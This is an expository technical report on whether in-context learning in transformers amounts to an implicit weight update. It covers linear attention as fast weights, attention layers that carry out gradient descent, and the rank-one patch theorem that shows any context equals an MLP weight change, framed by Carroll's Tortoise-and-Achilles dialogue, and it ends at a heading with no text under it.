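# In-context learning as an implicit weight update in transformers

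## Prompts, weights and the difference between a premise and a rule

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task it encounters only in its prompt, the text it receives as input, without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Several lines of research nevertheless describe the prompt as if it changed the weights. Some show that part of a model can run a learning procedure on the examples in its prompt, and one result expresses the effect of any prompt as an equivalent change in weights. Others find that a few examples produce a single list of numbers that is enough to make the model do the task. Whether these descriptions are right depends partly on mathematics and experiment, and partly on what it takes for a reasoner to follow a rule rather than merely know it.

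*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts for naming a country's capital. The first pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, each as a question with its answer, and then gives Egypt with no answer. The second gives the instruction "Map a country to its capital city", followed by Egypt. Only Egypt appears in both prompts, but anyone would expect Cairo from both. The worked pairs are called demonstrations, and the new input, Egypt, is called the query.

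A developer could also teach the model the task without either prompt, by training it further on pairs of countries and capitals until "Egypt" alone produces "Cairo". This is called fine-tuning, and it does change the weights.

The name "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The paper compares fine-tuning, which typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, with three ways of prompting. Few-shot prompts usually held 10 to 100 demonstrations, about as many as fit in GPT-3's context window. One-shot prompts held one demonstration, and zero-shot prompts held only an instruction. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. The weights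 were the same in all three conditions, so the gain came from the demonstrations in the prompt.

In a footnote, Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model reading a prompt learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training. The two are hard to tell apart in the capitals task. A large model's training data almost certainly included the fact that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, so the demonstrations may only indicate which fact about Egypt to produce.

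Most of the later theory concerns demonstrations. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that this focus is too narrow. They count as in-context learning any case in which earlier parts of a sequence make later parts more predictable in a non-trivial way. Their spectrum runs from working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, through instructions and role-play, to extrapolating a series of numbers. For the question about rules, in-context learning has to mean something in between, which is doing a task specified only in the prompt, whether by examples or by instructions. Their objection still matters here, because a proof about demonstrations does not automatically hold for instructions, even where both prompts produce "Cairo".

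### From prompt to answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its basic task is to compute a probability for each possible next token given the tokens so far (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, so that it can do arithmetic on it. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 entries.

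The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (96 in GPT-3). *Transformers*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), describes each token position as having its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector combined with information about the token's position. Each block has two main components, attention and a feed-forward network, each of which reads from the stream and adds its output back. A rescaling step before each component keeps the numbers in a workable range.

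Attention carries information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that run side by side, and a head does its work in a few steps. At position i, where the rescaled running vector is x, the head multiplies x by three weight matrices to get three new vectors:

qᵢ = xᵢW_Q  kᵢ = xᵢW_K  vᵢ = xᵢW_V

These are the query vector, the key and the value. (The query vector has nothing special to do with the query in the prompt; every token gets one.) The head compares the query vector at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i. It takes their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and divides by the square root of the keys' length:

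score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A larger score means a closer match. A function by the name of softmax turns the scores into positive shares αᵢⱼ that add up to one, and the head then forms a mixture of the values in those proportions:

headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

A final weight matrix, W_O, combines the outputs of all the heads into one vector, which the block adds to the residual stream at position i. In the capitals prompt, a head at the last position could put most of its attention on the positions of Tokyo, Santiago and Paris. Its output would then bring some information about capitals to the last position, where the model predicts the answer.

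The feed-forward network, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), comes next. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b₁ and b₂ are further weights that the network adds. Within a block, the MLP uses the same matrices at every position and receives only the vector at its own position. Jurafsky and Martin point out that attention is the only component with input from other tokens. So Japan and Tokyo can affect the answer for Egypt only through what attention adds to the stream. Several results on implicit weight updates start from that fact.

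After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Cairo" gets the highest probability.

Each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the keys and values for the Japan and Chile examples are the same whether Egypt or Peru comes afterwards. A model that is generating text therefore computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Each new token has its own query vector, which the heads compare with the stored keys. The keys and values for each position in the demonstrations remain available for as long as the demonstrations stay in the context. If someone deletes the demonstrations and starts a fresh run, those keys and values are gone.

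### Weights and activations

The matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and those of the MLP, are weights. They stay the same whether the prompt is about capitals or cookery. The query vectors, keys, values, shares and residual streams are activations, temporary numbers computed from one particular input. (Textbooks often call the shares αᵢⱼ "attention weights", although they are activations.) In *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) state the standard view that prompting changes the context and the activations but not the weights.

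Training does the reverse. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did, and for language models this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If "Cairo" was correct and got a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. The training program then works out the gradient, which records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction:

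W ← W − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this step over enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of new data, such as the list of capitals.

One form of fine-tuning is especially handy for comparison with prompts, because it keeps the new learning apart from the old. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices A and B next to it, so that an input x now gives

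h = xW + xAB

The product AB has the same shape as W but is built from far fewer adjustable numbers. If W is a square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, it has about 151 million entries, while an A with eight columns and a B with eight rows have fewer than 200,000 in total. Jurafsky and Martin note that because AB has W's shape, one can add it to W or subtract it again, and swap in a different module for a different domain. A developer who trained such a module on capitals would have a rule in the weights that anyone could switch on and off.

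### The Tortoise and the notebook

The difference between having a rule written down and having it at work is the subject of a short comic dialogue that the philosophical journal *Mind* printed in 1895. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, seats Achilles on the Tortoise's back with an enormous notebook and gives the pair two steps from the first proposition of Euclid, with the conclusion:

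- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles is sure that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise gets him to concede that a reader might accept A and B but not the hypothetical statement "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise then takes the role of that reader and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

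Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the hypothetical as well. The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it in the notebook as C. Achilles then says that Z follows, because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, and that a reader might accept A, B and C without seeing that it is true. So Achilles writes it down as D, and the Tortoise accepts D too.

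Achilles now thinks he has won. He says that if the Tortoise still refused, Logic would take it by the throat and tell it that, having accepted A, B, C and D, it must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that whatever Logic says is worth writing down, and has him enter that sentence as E. When the narrator passes the spot again some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

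The Tortoise accepts every statement Achilles proposes, including the one that connects A and B with Z, but never draws the conclusion. Each time, Achilles takes the rule that should get the Tortoise from the premises to the conclusion and adds it as another premise, but a rule added as a premise still needs something to apply it.

It would be rash to draw more than that from the story. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to a journal issue about the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime and that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution. Carroll's purpose is also uncertain, and his only known comments on it are in his correspondence with the editor of *Mind*.

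### Where does the prompt's rule go?

A premise is a statement that a reasoner takes as given and reasons from. A rule of inference licenses or produces the step from premises to conclusion, and is not itself one of the premises. As with line C in Carroll's story, we can ask whether the rule in the capitals prompt becomes another premise or changes whatever applies the premises.

At first, an instruction in a prompt seems to be a premise. "Map a country to its capital city" enters the model as a sequence of tokens, exactly as "Egypt" does. The same matrices turn both into keys and values, which go into the same cache. The cache resembles the notebook in which Lewis Carroll's Achilles writes down premises. The instruction adds entries to the cache, and the frozen weights process them, whereas fine-tuning on capitals would change the weights.

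The fact that a model's weights are fixed does not show that a rule in its prompt is only a premise. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar shortcut, which they call the redescription fallacy, in which someone argues that because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Calling the rule merely something the model has read, because the prompt is input, overlooks that a prompt can change an output in the same way a different weight would. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 2, so that an input of 3 gives 6. If some earlier text has the effect of adding 1 to the input, the output is 8, although the weight is still 2. A model without the text and with a weight of 8/3 would also turn 3 into 8. Someone who saw only this input and output could not tell whether the text or a different weight had produced the 8.

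An implicit weight update is a change of weights that nobody carries out, but that would give the same output as the context does. In the sum, it is the difference between 8/3 and 2. Real models are vastly more complicated, but there are reasons to doubt the notebook picture for them too. For instance, the comparison by Davidson and colleagues relies on function vectors, which are sums of the average outputs of a few attention heads. Adding these vectors to a run can make a model do a task even when the prompt contains no trace of it.

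The literature has no agreed test for what counts as changing the thing that applies the premises. The four criteria below are this report's own, based on what one would hope to find in a trained weight, and no source proposes them as a set.

1. One change serves all queries: the alteration that yields Cairo for Egypt also yields Lima for Peru, with no fresh alteration for each country.
2. Behaviour runs through that change: if a researcher takes the alteration out and leaves the rest of the computation alone, the model stops answering with capitals.
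3. The change survives removal of the text: after someone deletes the demonstrations or the instruction, "Egypt" still brings out "Cairo".
4. Later text cannot cancel the change merely by denying it: a closing line to the effect that countries do not map to their capitals leaves the answer at Cairo.

The LoRA module for capitals meets three of the criteria for a rule. The same AB multiplies every input, a developer can subtract it to see whether the behaviour disappears, and it needs no demonstrations in the prompt. It may not meet the last criterion, resistance to instructions in the prompt. A prompt cannot change the numbers in AB, but it can change the answer, because a model fine-tuned on capitals may still follow instructions. This has to be measured for both trained and prompted rules.

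An ordinary prompt, by contrast, stops working almost by definition when its text is removed, because its keys and values are removed too. Removal becomes an interesting test only when researchers take something from a run that had the demonstrations, insert it into a run that never had them, and check whether the model still answers "Egypt" with "Cairo".

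## How an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent

A prompt leaves a key and a value in the cache for every token. In a simplified kind of attention, a single weight matrix multiplying its input can give exactly the same outputs as attending to these stored keys and values.

The simplification is to leave out softmax and use the dot product of query vector and key directly as the share. The result is linear attention, in which a head outputs

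output = Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q)

From here on vectors are columns rather than rows, so a matrix stands to the left of the vector it multiplies. The dot product kⱼ · q is then kⱼᵀq, where kⱼᵀ is the key laid on its side as a row. Moving the brackets does not affect the result:

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼᵀq) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q = Wq

A column vector times a row vector is a matrix, called their outer product. Adding up the outer products for all the stored examples gives a matrix W, and the head multiplies the query vector by W just as it would by a trained weight matrix. If two examples have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 5 and 7, W is the row (5, 7). The query (1, 0) then gives 5, (0, 1) gives 7, and (1, 1), which matches both keys, gives 12.

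W depends on the demonstrations but not on the query vector, so the same W applies to every query. In this respect it acts like a weight change. But W is built from the demonstrations' keys and values, so it is lost when the demonstrations are removed, unless someone has saved it.

Softmax prevents this rearrangement. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so regrouping the terms can no longer separate the query vector from the keys.

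### Fast weights and the dual form

The idea of a network that writes temporary weights for another is about 25 years older than the transformer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace it to systems that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1991 and 1992. In these, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights keeps changing the weights of a "fast" network as the input arrives. Other researchers had proposed quickly changing weights before, but no network had learned by gradient descent to compute such changes. Producing a whole matrix at every step would take an enormous output, so the slow network produces two vectors and the system adds their outer product to the fast weights. Schlag and colleagues showed that attention without softmax is the same system:

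Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ  outputᵢ = Wᵢqᵢ

W_Q, W_K and W_V are the slow weights, and the running sum of outer products is the fast weight matrix.

A matrix of fixed size has limited room. If keys have d entries, at most d of them can be perpendicular to one another. Any further key overlaps with some of the others, and a query vector that matches it also brings up part of their values, much as (1, 1) brought up the sum of 5 and 7. Ordinary attention keeps the whole list and relies on softmax to pick out single entries sharply. According to Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, linear transformers perform well below ordinary ones in practice. Schlag and colleagues reduced the interference by first looking up what W already gives for the new key, and then adding only a correction:

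W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960, and β sets the size of the correction.

Both ways of writing to W are gradient steps, but on different losses, which Irie and Gershman derive. For the delta rule, the loss is the squared error ½‖v − Wk‖², which is zero when W gives the right value for the key. For plain addition, it is −vᵀWk, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the output grows in the direction of v. So every linear attention layer takes a gradient step on some loss, whatever its trained weights are. The statement "attention does gradient descent" is therefore informative only when the loss measures success at the task in the prompt.

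The equivalence also runs the other way. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, consider a linear layer that starts with weights W₀ and goes through ordinary training on inputs x₁ to x_T. Each gradient step adds the outer product of an error signal eₜ and the input xₜ, so the finished layer computes

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ(xₜ · x)

The sum is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. This is the layer's dual form, and the mathematics goes back to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. The dual form keeps every training input. If a new input x is perpendicular to all of them, the output is W₀x, the same as before training.

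In the dual form, a fine-tuned linear layer can also be described exactly as a list of entries for the weights to operate on, so being such a list is not enough to make cached examples premises. Irie and colleagues call two systems equivalent if they give the same output for every input, however much their computations differ. Because the identity holds for any linear layer and any loss, it does not show that a model learns from its prompt. Dai and colleagues used it to describe in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, Ren and Liu (2023) objected that this was more of a formal resemblance, with the loss and the training data left unspecified.

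### A layer that does regression

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, specify both. Their task is linear regression. Each prompt comes with its own hidden matrix, every demonstration pairs an input x with that matrix times x, and the model has to predict the output for a new x. Someone who solved this by ordinary training would start from some matrix W₀ and reduce the squared error over the N demonstrations:

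L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

This is already a sum of outer products, each of an error and an input. An attention layer can produce it if its keys are the inputs and its values are the errors. von Oswald and colleagues put x and y into the same token, one above the other, and choose the following matrices (a semicolon separates the upper row of blocks from the lower, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is):

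- W_K = W_Q = (I, 0; 0, 0). The key and the query vector keep x and drop y, so the dot product compares inputs only.
- W_V = (0, 0; W₀, −I). The value is W₀x − y, the starting model's error on that demonstration, in the slot for y.
- P = (η/N)I. This output matrix, the counterpart of W_O, scales the result by the learning rate.

Keys and values come only from the demonstrations, and the layer adds its output to every token. This changes each demonstration from (x, y) to (x, y − ΔWx) and the query from (x, −W₀x) to (x, −(W₀ + ΔW)x). Reversing the sign of the query's second entry gives (W₀ + ΔW)x, the regression model's prediction after one step of gradient descent.

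The layer leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts from each y the amount that the gradient step would have added to the model's prediction. The remaining errors are the same as if the model had been updated and the targets kept, so another layer with the same matrices can take the next step, and K layers in a row carry out K steps.

In a small example, the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the hidden rule is to double the input, and the query is 3. The starting weight is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is summed over the examples rather than averaged, which keeps the numbers simple and only changes P's multiplier from η/N to η.

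In gradient descent, the model starts with weight 0 and predicts 0 for both examples, so its errors are −2 and −4, and the gradient is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. The weight moves to 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the prediction for 3 is 3. In the attention layer, the dot products of the query with the two inputs are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. The values are the errors with their signs changed, 2 and 4, so the output is 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.

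Further layers continue as follows:

| Layers | Lower slots of the demonstrations | Lower slot of the query | Weight after as many gradient steps | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | −5.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The true answer is 6, and each layer halves the remaining distance to it. The loss behind plain addition would have given the same first step, because a model that predicts 0 has an error equal in size to y. It would then have added 1 to the weight at every step and continued past 2.

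The learning rate is part of P, one of the frozen weights that define the learning procedure, so the demonstrations in the prompt supply data but cannot adjust the rate. If every number in the example were ten times larger, with demonstrations (10, 20) and (20, 40) and the query 30, one layer would give 0.1 × (20×300 + 40×600) = 3,000, where the right answer is 60. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned their rate for inputs between −1 and 1, and they report that the error grows quickly outside that range for both gradient descent and attention.

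### The best that one layer can do

There are many ways to set the weights of an attention layer, so one would like to know whether von Oswald's has anything special about it. For a single layer it does. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, consider one layer of linear attention and an endless supply of random regression tasks. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, each prompt has a freshly drawn rule, and the outputs contain some noise. Mahankali and colleagues prove that any setting of the weights with the lowest possible average squared error makes the layer output

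η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

for some positive η. This is one gradient step from a starting weight of zero, as in the example.

The proof compares the layer with the best possible predictor for this task, which is ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights. The layer's average error is a constant plus the average squared distance between its implied weights and those of ridge regression. Matching ridge regression exactly would require inverting a matrix computed from the inputs, which a single linear attention layer cannot do, and the closest it can get is one step of gradient descent.

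The theorem reflects the layer's limits as well as the merits of gradient descent. When Mahankali and colleagues drew the outputs from nonlinear rules, such as a neural network with random weights, the best single layer still took one gradient step on *linear* regression. They suggest this is probably because the layer's architecture prevents it from using more complex structure.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, obtained a similar result independently, and allowed inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The optimum is then a preconditioned step, one that has a different size in each direction. If the inputs have variance λᵢ in direction i and there are n demonstrations, the step in that direction is proportional to

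1 / [ ((n + 1)/n)λᵢ + (1/n)Σₖλₖ ]

With many demonstrations, this step size approaches 1/λᵢ, so the layer takes shorter steps in directions where the inputs vary more. With few demonstrations, the last term matters more and shortens every step, which guards against overfitting to a small sample.

"Optimal" here means optimal on average. For one-dimensional inputs with variance 1 and two demonstrations, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.25 on the summed gradient. If the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the layer would output 7.5 for the query 3, overshooting the correct value of 6.

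The guarantees weaken with depth. Ahn and colleagues prove that L layers whose matrices have a certain sparse form carry out exactly L preconditioned steps. They prove that such a solution is optimal for two layers if the matrices are also symmetric and the inputs vary equally in all directions. For more layers, they show only that it is a critical point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss need not be at its minimum. Mahankali and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that the gradient can become arbitrarily small, not that it reaches zero.

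### Beyond linear attention and regression

The capitals prompt doesn't meet any of the assumptions behind these theorems, because a language model's attention heads use softmax, the task is not regression, and Japan and Tokyo are separate tokens.

The token format is the easiest of the three to relax. von Oswald and colleagues construct an extra attention layer, with or without softmax, that uses position information to copy each y into the token of its x, so the next layer can proceed as before. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, changes the layer instead. Linear attention always multiplies three matrices that come from the same input, so getting the product of only two requires padding the prompt with extra entries. Adding a constant matrix to each of the three factors removes this restriction, and Hagiwara uses the extended layer for gradient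 descent on ridge regression with a more natural prompt. Von Oswald's construction also has every demonstration draw on all the others, while a token in a GPT-style model can draw only on earlier ones. Ren and Liu mention later work in which this one-directional attention resembled online gradient descent, which updates after each example instead of after the whole set.

An MLP placed before the attention layer can turn each x into a list of features, which the layer then uses for regression. Von Oswald and colleagues show that this covers nonlinear rules, although the gradient step still changes only the final, linear part of the model. Later papers cover classification, which is closer to choosing a word. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), softmax transformers with several layers fit a standard classification model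 to the demonstrations and output its weights. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a more general proof, for softmax attention with several heads and convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Earlier constructions that were as general used ReLU instead of softmax.

Ren and Liu handle softmax by replacing each key k and query q with longer feature vectors φ(k) and φ(q), chosen so that φ(k) · φ(q) equals the exponential that softmax computes. The brackets can then be moved as before, and a softmax layer with any weights and any tokens is equivalent to one gradient step on a model of the form Wφ(x). However, the loss is again the one behind plain addition, which rewards agreement and does not measure error. The total by which softmax divides also depends on the query, so the step size varies between queries unless one keeps track of that total separately.

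*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) finds that, on Gaussian inputs, the output of softmax attention approaches that of linear attention (with a normalising factor) as the prompt gets longer. Linear attention did consistently better on the paper's regression task, though the gap shrank with longer prompts. On a classification task in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), softmax attention did better. It corresponded to gradient descent with an adjustable measure of similarity between inputs, and with a learning rate that adapts to the prompt, which von Oswald's layer lacks.

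A single attention layer can also carry out several steps if it runs repeatedly. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), one layer estimates the regression weights, adds the estimate to the prompt as a new token, and runs again on the longer prompt. Later computation can then use the improved weights like any other entry in the context.

*In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. It first constructs, for each algorithm in a broad class, a single-head softmax attention layer that approximates the algorithm to any desired accuracy. The layer computes functions of the error wᵀx − y, where w is the current weight vector of the regression model. In the paper's first version, from 2025, every token contains a copy of w beside x and y, and the layer returns each example's contribution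 to the gradient. With w = 0, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) contribute −2 and −8.

Their main theorem shows that a single module of two softmax layers with fixed weights can imitate every algorithm in the class, without a separate layer for each, provided that the prompt describes the algorithm. The prompt contains the entries of the W_K, W_Q and W_V that a specialised head would have had, alongside the data that head would have worked on. Changing the weight entries in the prompt can switch the same module from gradient descent to ridge regression. The result covers only algorithms that a single attention head can carry out, and only modules without MLPs. A follow-up, *In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, proves that a fixed transformer can also chain such prompt programs together.

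Swapping the numbers in these prompts changes what Hu and colleagues' module does as thoroughly as retraining would. Yet the algorithm is in the prompt as data, in the same form as the examples, and it has an effect only because the frozen weights are set up to apply whatever algorithm the prompt contains. The module therefore supplies what Lewis Carroll's Achilles lacked, which was something to apply the rules in his notebook. The rule in the prompt is still a premise, as the rules in the notebook were.

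A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find quite different ones, so it doesn't show that language models work this way. For a single linear layer, Mahankali and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that an idealised form of training arrives at the optimal gradient step. No such proof covers a deep language model with softmax. Constructions also exist for rival algorithms, so they can't show which one a trained model uses. For example, transformers can represent Newton's iteration, which approaches the exact regression solution by inverting a matrix in stages. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) cites a comparison in which a trained 12-layer transformer came closer to Newton's iteration than to gradient descent.

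Existence proofs can be even weaker evidence about training. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a single softmax layer with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt, which is a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to words. Finding that prompt requires solving a system of equations for the layer's particular weights. Because the layer is untrained, its success with a suitable prompt cannot be evidence of anything it learned.

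## The proof that any context equals a change of weights

In July 2025, Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google published a theorem that applies to whatever weights a model already has, whereas constructions such as von Oswald's choose weights to carry out a particular learning procedure. The theorem shows that a transformer block would give the same output without any given context if one matrix in its MLP were changed, and it gives a formula for the change to that matrix.

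The formula is easiest to see with single numbers. In the earlier example, text that added 1 to an input of 3 had the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 8/3. The weight rises by 2/3, which is the old weight times the amount the text added, divided by the input (2 × 1 / 3). In a transformer the input is a vector and the weight is a matrix, but the change has the same form.

### The formula and its proof

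In the simplest kind of block, the MLP receives a vector from attention and begins by multiplying it by a matrix W. Let A(C, x) be the vector that reaches the MLP at the query's position when context C comes before the query x, and A(x) the vector when the query stands alone. In the capitals prompt, C is the worked pairs and x is Egypt. The difference

δ = A(C, x) − A(x)

is everything that the context contributes to the MLP's input at that position. To make up for deleting the context, we need a ΔW for which (W + ΔW)A(x) equals WA(C, x), which means that ΔW times A(x) must equal Wδ. The theorem's answer is

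ΔW = W δ A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

where |A(x)|² is the sum of the squared entries of A(x), or A(x)ᵀA(x). Multiplying ΔW by A(x) puts this same number above and below the line, where it cancels and leaves Wδ. Everything after the first matrix then works on the same numbers as it would with the context, so the output is the same too. The only condition is that A(x) is not zero. Because ΔW is a column vector, Wδ, times a row vector, A(x)ᵀ, it is a rank-one patch.

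Many other matrices have the same effect on this query as ΔW, because we can add to ΔW any matrix N that turns A(x) into zero. Dherin and colleagues single out the patch with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Their formula gives that patch because every row of ΔW is a multiple of A(x)ᵀ, while every row of N is perpendicular to it. By the Pythagorean theorem, the sum of the squared entries of ΔW + N equals the sum for ΔW plus the sum for N, so any nonzero N increases the norm. Because its rows are multiples of A(x)ᵀ, the smallest patch also has no effect on vectors perpendicular to A(x).

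In real blocks, a skip connection adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, so the block's output is A(C, x) + MLP(A(C, x)). The patch to W corrects the MLP's part, but without the context the first term is A(x), which differs from A(C, x) by δ. Dherin and colleagues therefore add δ to the MLP's final bias, b₂. This is still a change of weights, but the amount added is just the context's contribution to the residual stream.

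### A patch for Egypt that does nothing for Peru

Suppose that W is the identity matrix, that vectors have two entries, and that the same context precedes each of three countries:

| Query | Vector without the context | Vector with the context | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Peru | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Kenya | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

For Egypt, the formula gives the patch (0, 0; 1, 0), which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the vector that was missing. This smallest patch for Egypt has no effect on vectors perpendicular to Egypt's, and Peru's is one of them. The patch turns Peru's vector into (0, 0), so Peru's answer stays as it was without the context.

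The right-hand column of the patch makes no difference to Egypt, so we can choose it to fit Peru. The resulting patch, (0, 1; 1, 0), is correct for both countries. But for Kenya it adds (1, 1) and gives (2, 2), where the context gives (1, 2). No other patch is correct for all three, because Egypt and Peru determine all four entries.

Kenya's vector is the sum of the other two, so what any matrix adds for Kenya must equal the sum of what it adds for Egypt and Peru. What the context adds does not follow this rule. With W as the identity, a single patch can replace a context exactly for every query only if δ depends linearly on A(x), which softmax attention does not guarantee. The exact patch therefore fails the first criterion for a rule that acts like a weight, which is that one change serves all queries. A single patch does not last for a whole answer either, because each new token the model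 generates requires its own.

### Patching a whole language model

The first version of the theorem covered only the last-position output of a simplified block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every position, to later blocks, and to the standard arrangement in which a rescaling step comes before each component. In that arrangement the MLP receives a rescaled vector while the skip connection carries the original, so the patches to W and b₂ use different versions of δ. The paper's five-block transformers, trained on linear regression with 50 demonstrations per prompt, matched the theory closely in every block.

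Innocenti and Achour also compared the patches, which differ at every position in the prompt. The pattern of similarities between positions looked much the same from block to block, but the patches for the last token showed no consistent relation across blocks. A single prompt therefore corresponds to many weight changes, one for each block and position.

One can patch a whole model block by block. With the right patch, the first block produces the same output at the query's position without the context as it would have with it. The second block therefore receives the correct vector and can be patched in turn, and so on through the last block. Dherin and colleagues' June 2026 revision includes a proof for such stacks, and in a ten-block transformer the patched and original outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

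*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) works out the further adjustments that current language models need. Google's Gemma models, for example, have no biases, so there is no b₂ to which δ could be added. Their MLP has two input matrices, each of which gets a rank-one patch, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. The MLP's output then goes through another rescaling step, which multiplies each entry by a trained scale factor. Goldwaser and colleagues change these factors to supply δ, which requires dividing each entry of δ by the corresponding entry of the MLP's output before scaling. If the output entry is close to zero, the change to the scale factor is very large, and so is the effect of any rounding error.

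They tested the method on Gemma 3 with a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the forecast, their algorithm first ran the original model with the full context, which included the prompt and all the tokens generated so far, and recorded the vector at every layer. It then computed new patches that reproduced these vectors without the context. If the patched model chose a different token, they recorded the mismatch and continued with the original model's choice.

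With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens. A more stable version of the patch, which puts most of δ into the MLP's last matrix and leaves a small remainder for the scale factors, raised agreement to 100%. Falcon-7B has no rescaling step after the MLP, and even the basic patch matched every token on it in bfloat16. The method also worked on a larger Gemma 3 model with an image in the context.

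Goldwaser and colleagues then state two general conditions for an exact patch. The MLP's first layer must be able to compensate for any change in its input, and its last layer must be able to produce any change in its output. Llama, Mistral and mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, meet both conditions. A block that rescales the MLP's output with fixed factors would not, because the rescaled output would have a maximum length and the context's contribution might be too large for it to reproduce. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

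These experiments confirm that the algebra holds in real models on real hardware. Apart from rounding errors, this result was almost guaranteed, because the algorithm computes each patch from the same vectors that the patch has to reproduce. The model still has to process the prompt, since computing each patch requires first running it with the context.

### Is the patch a step of learning?

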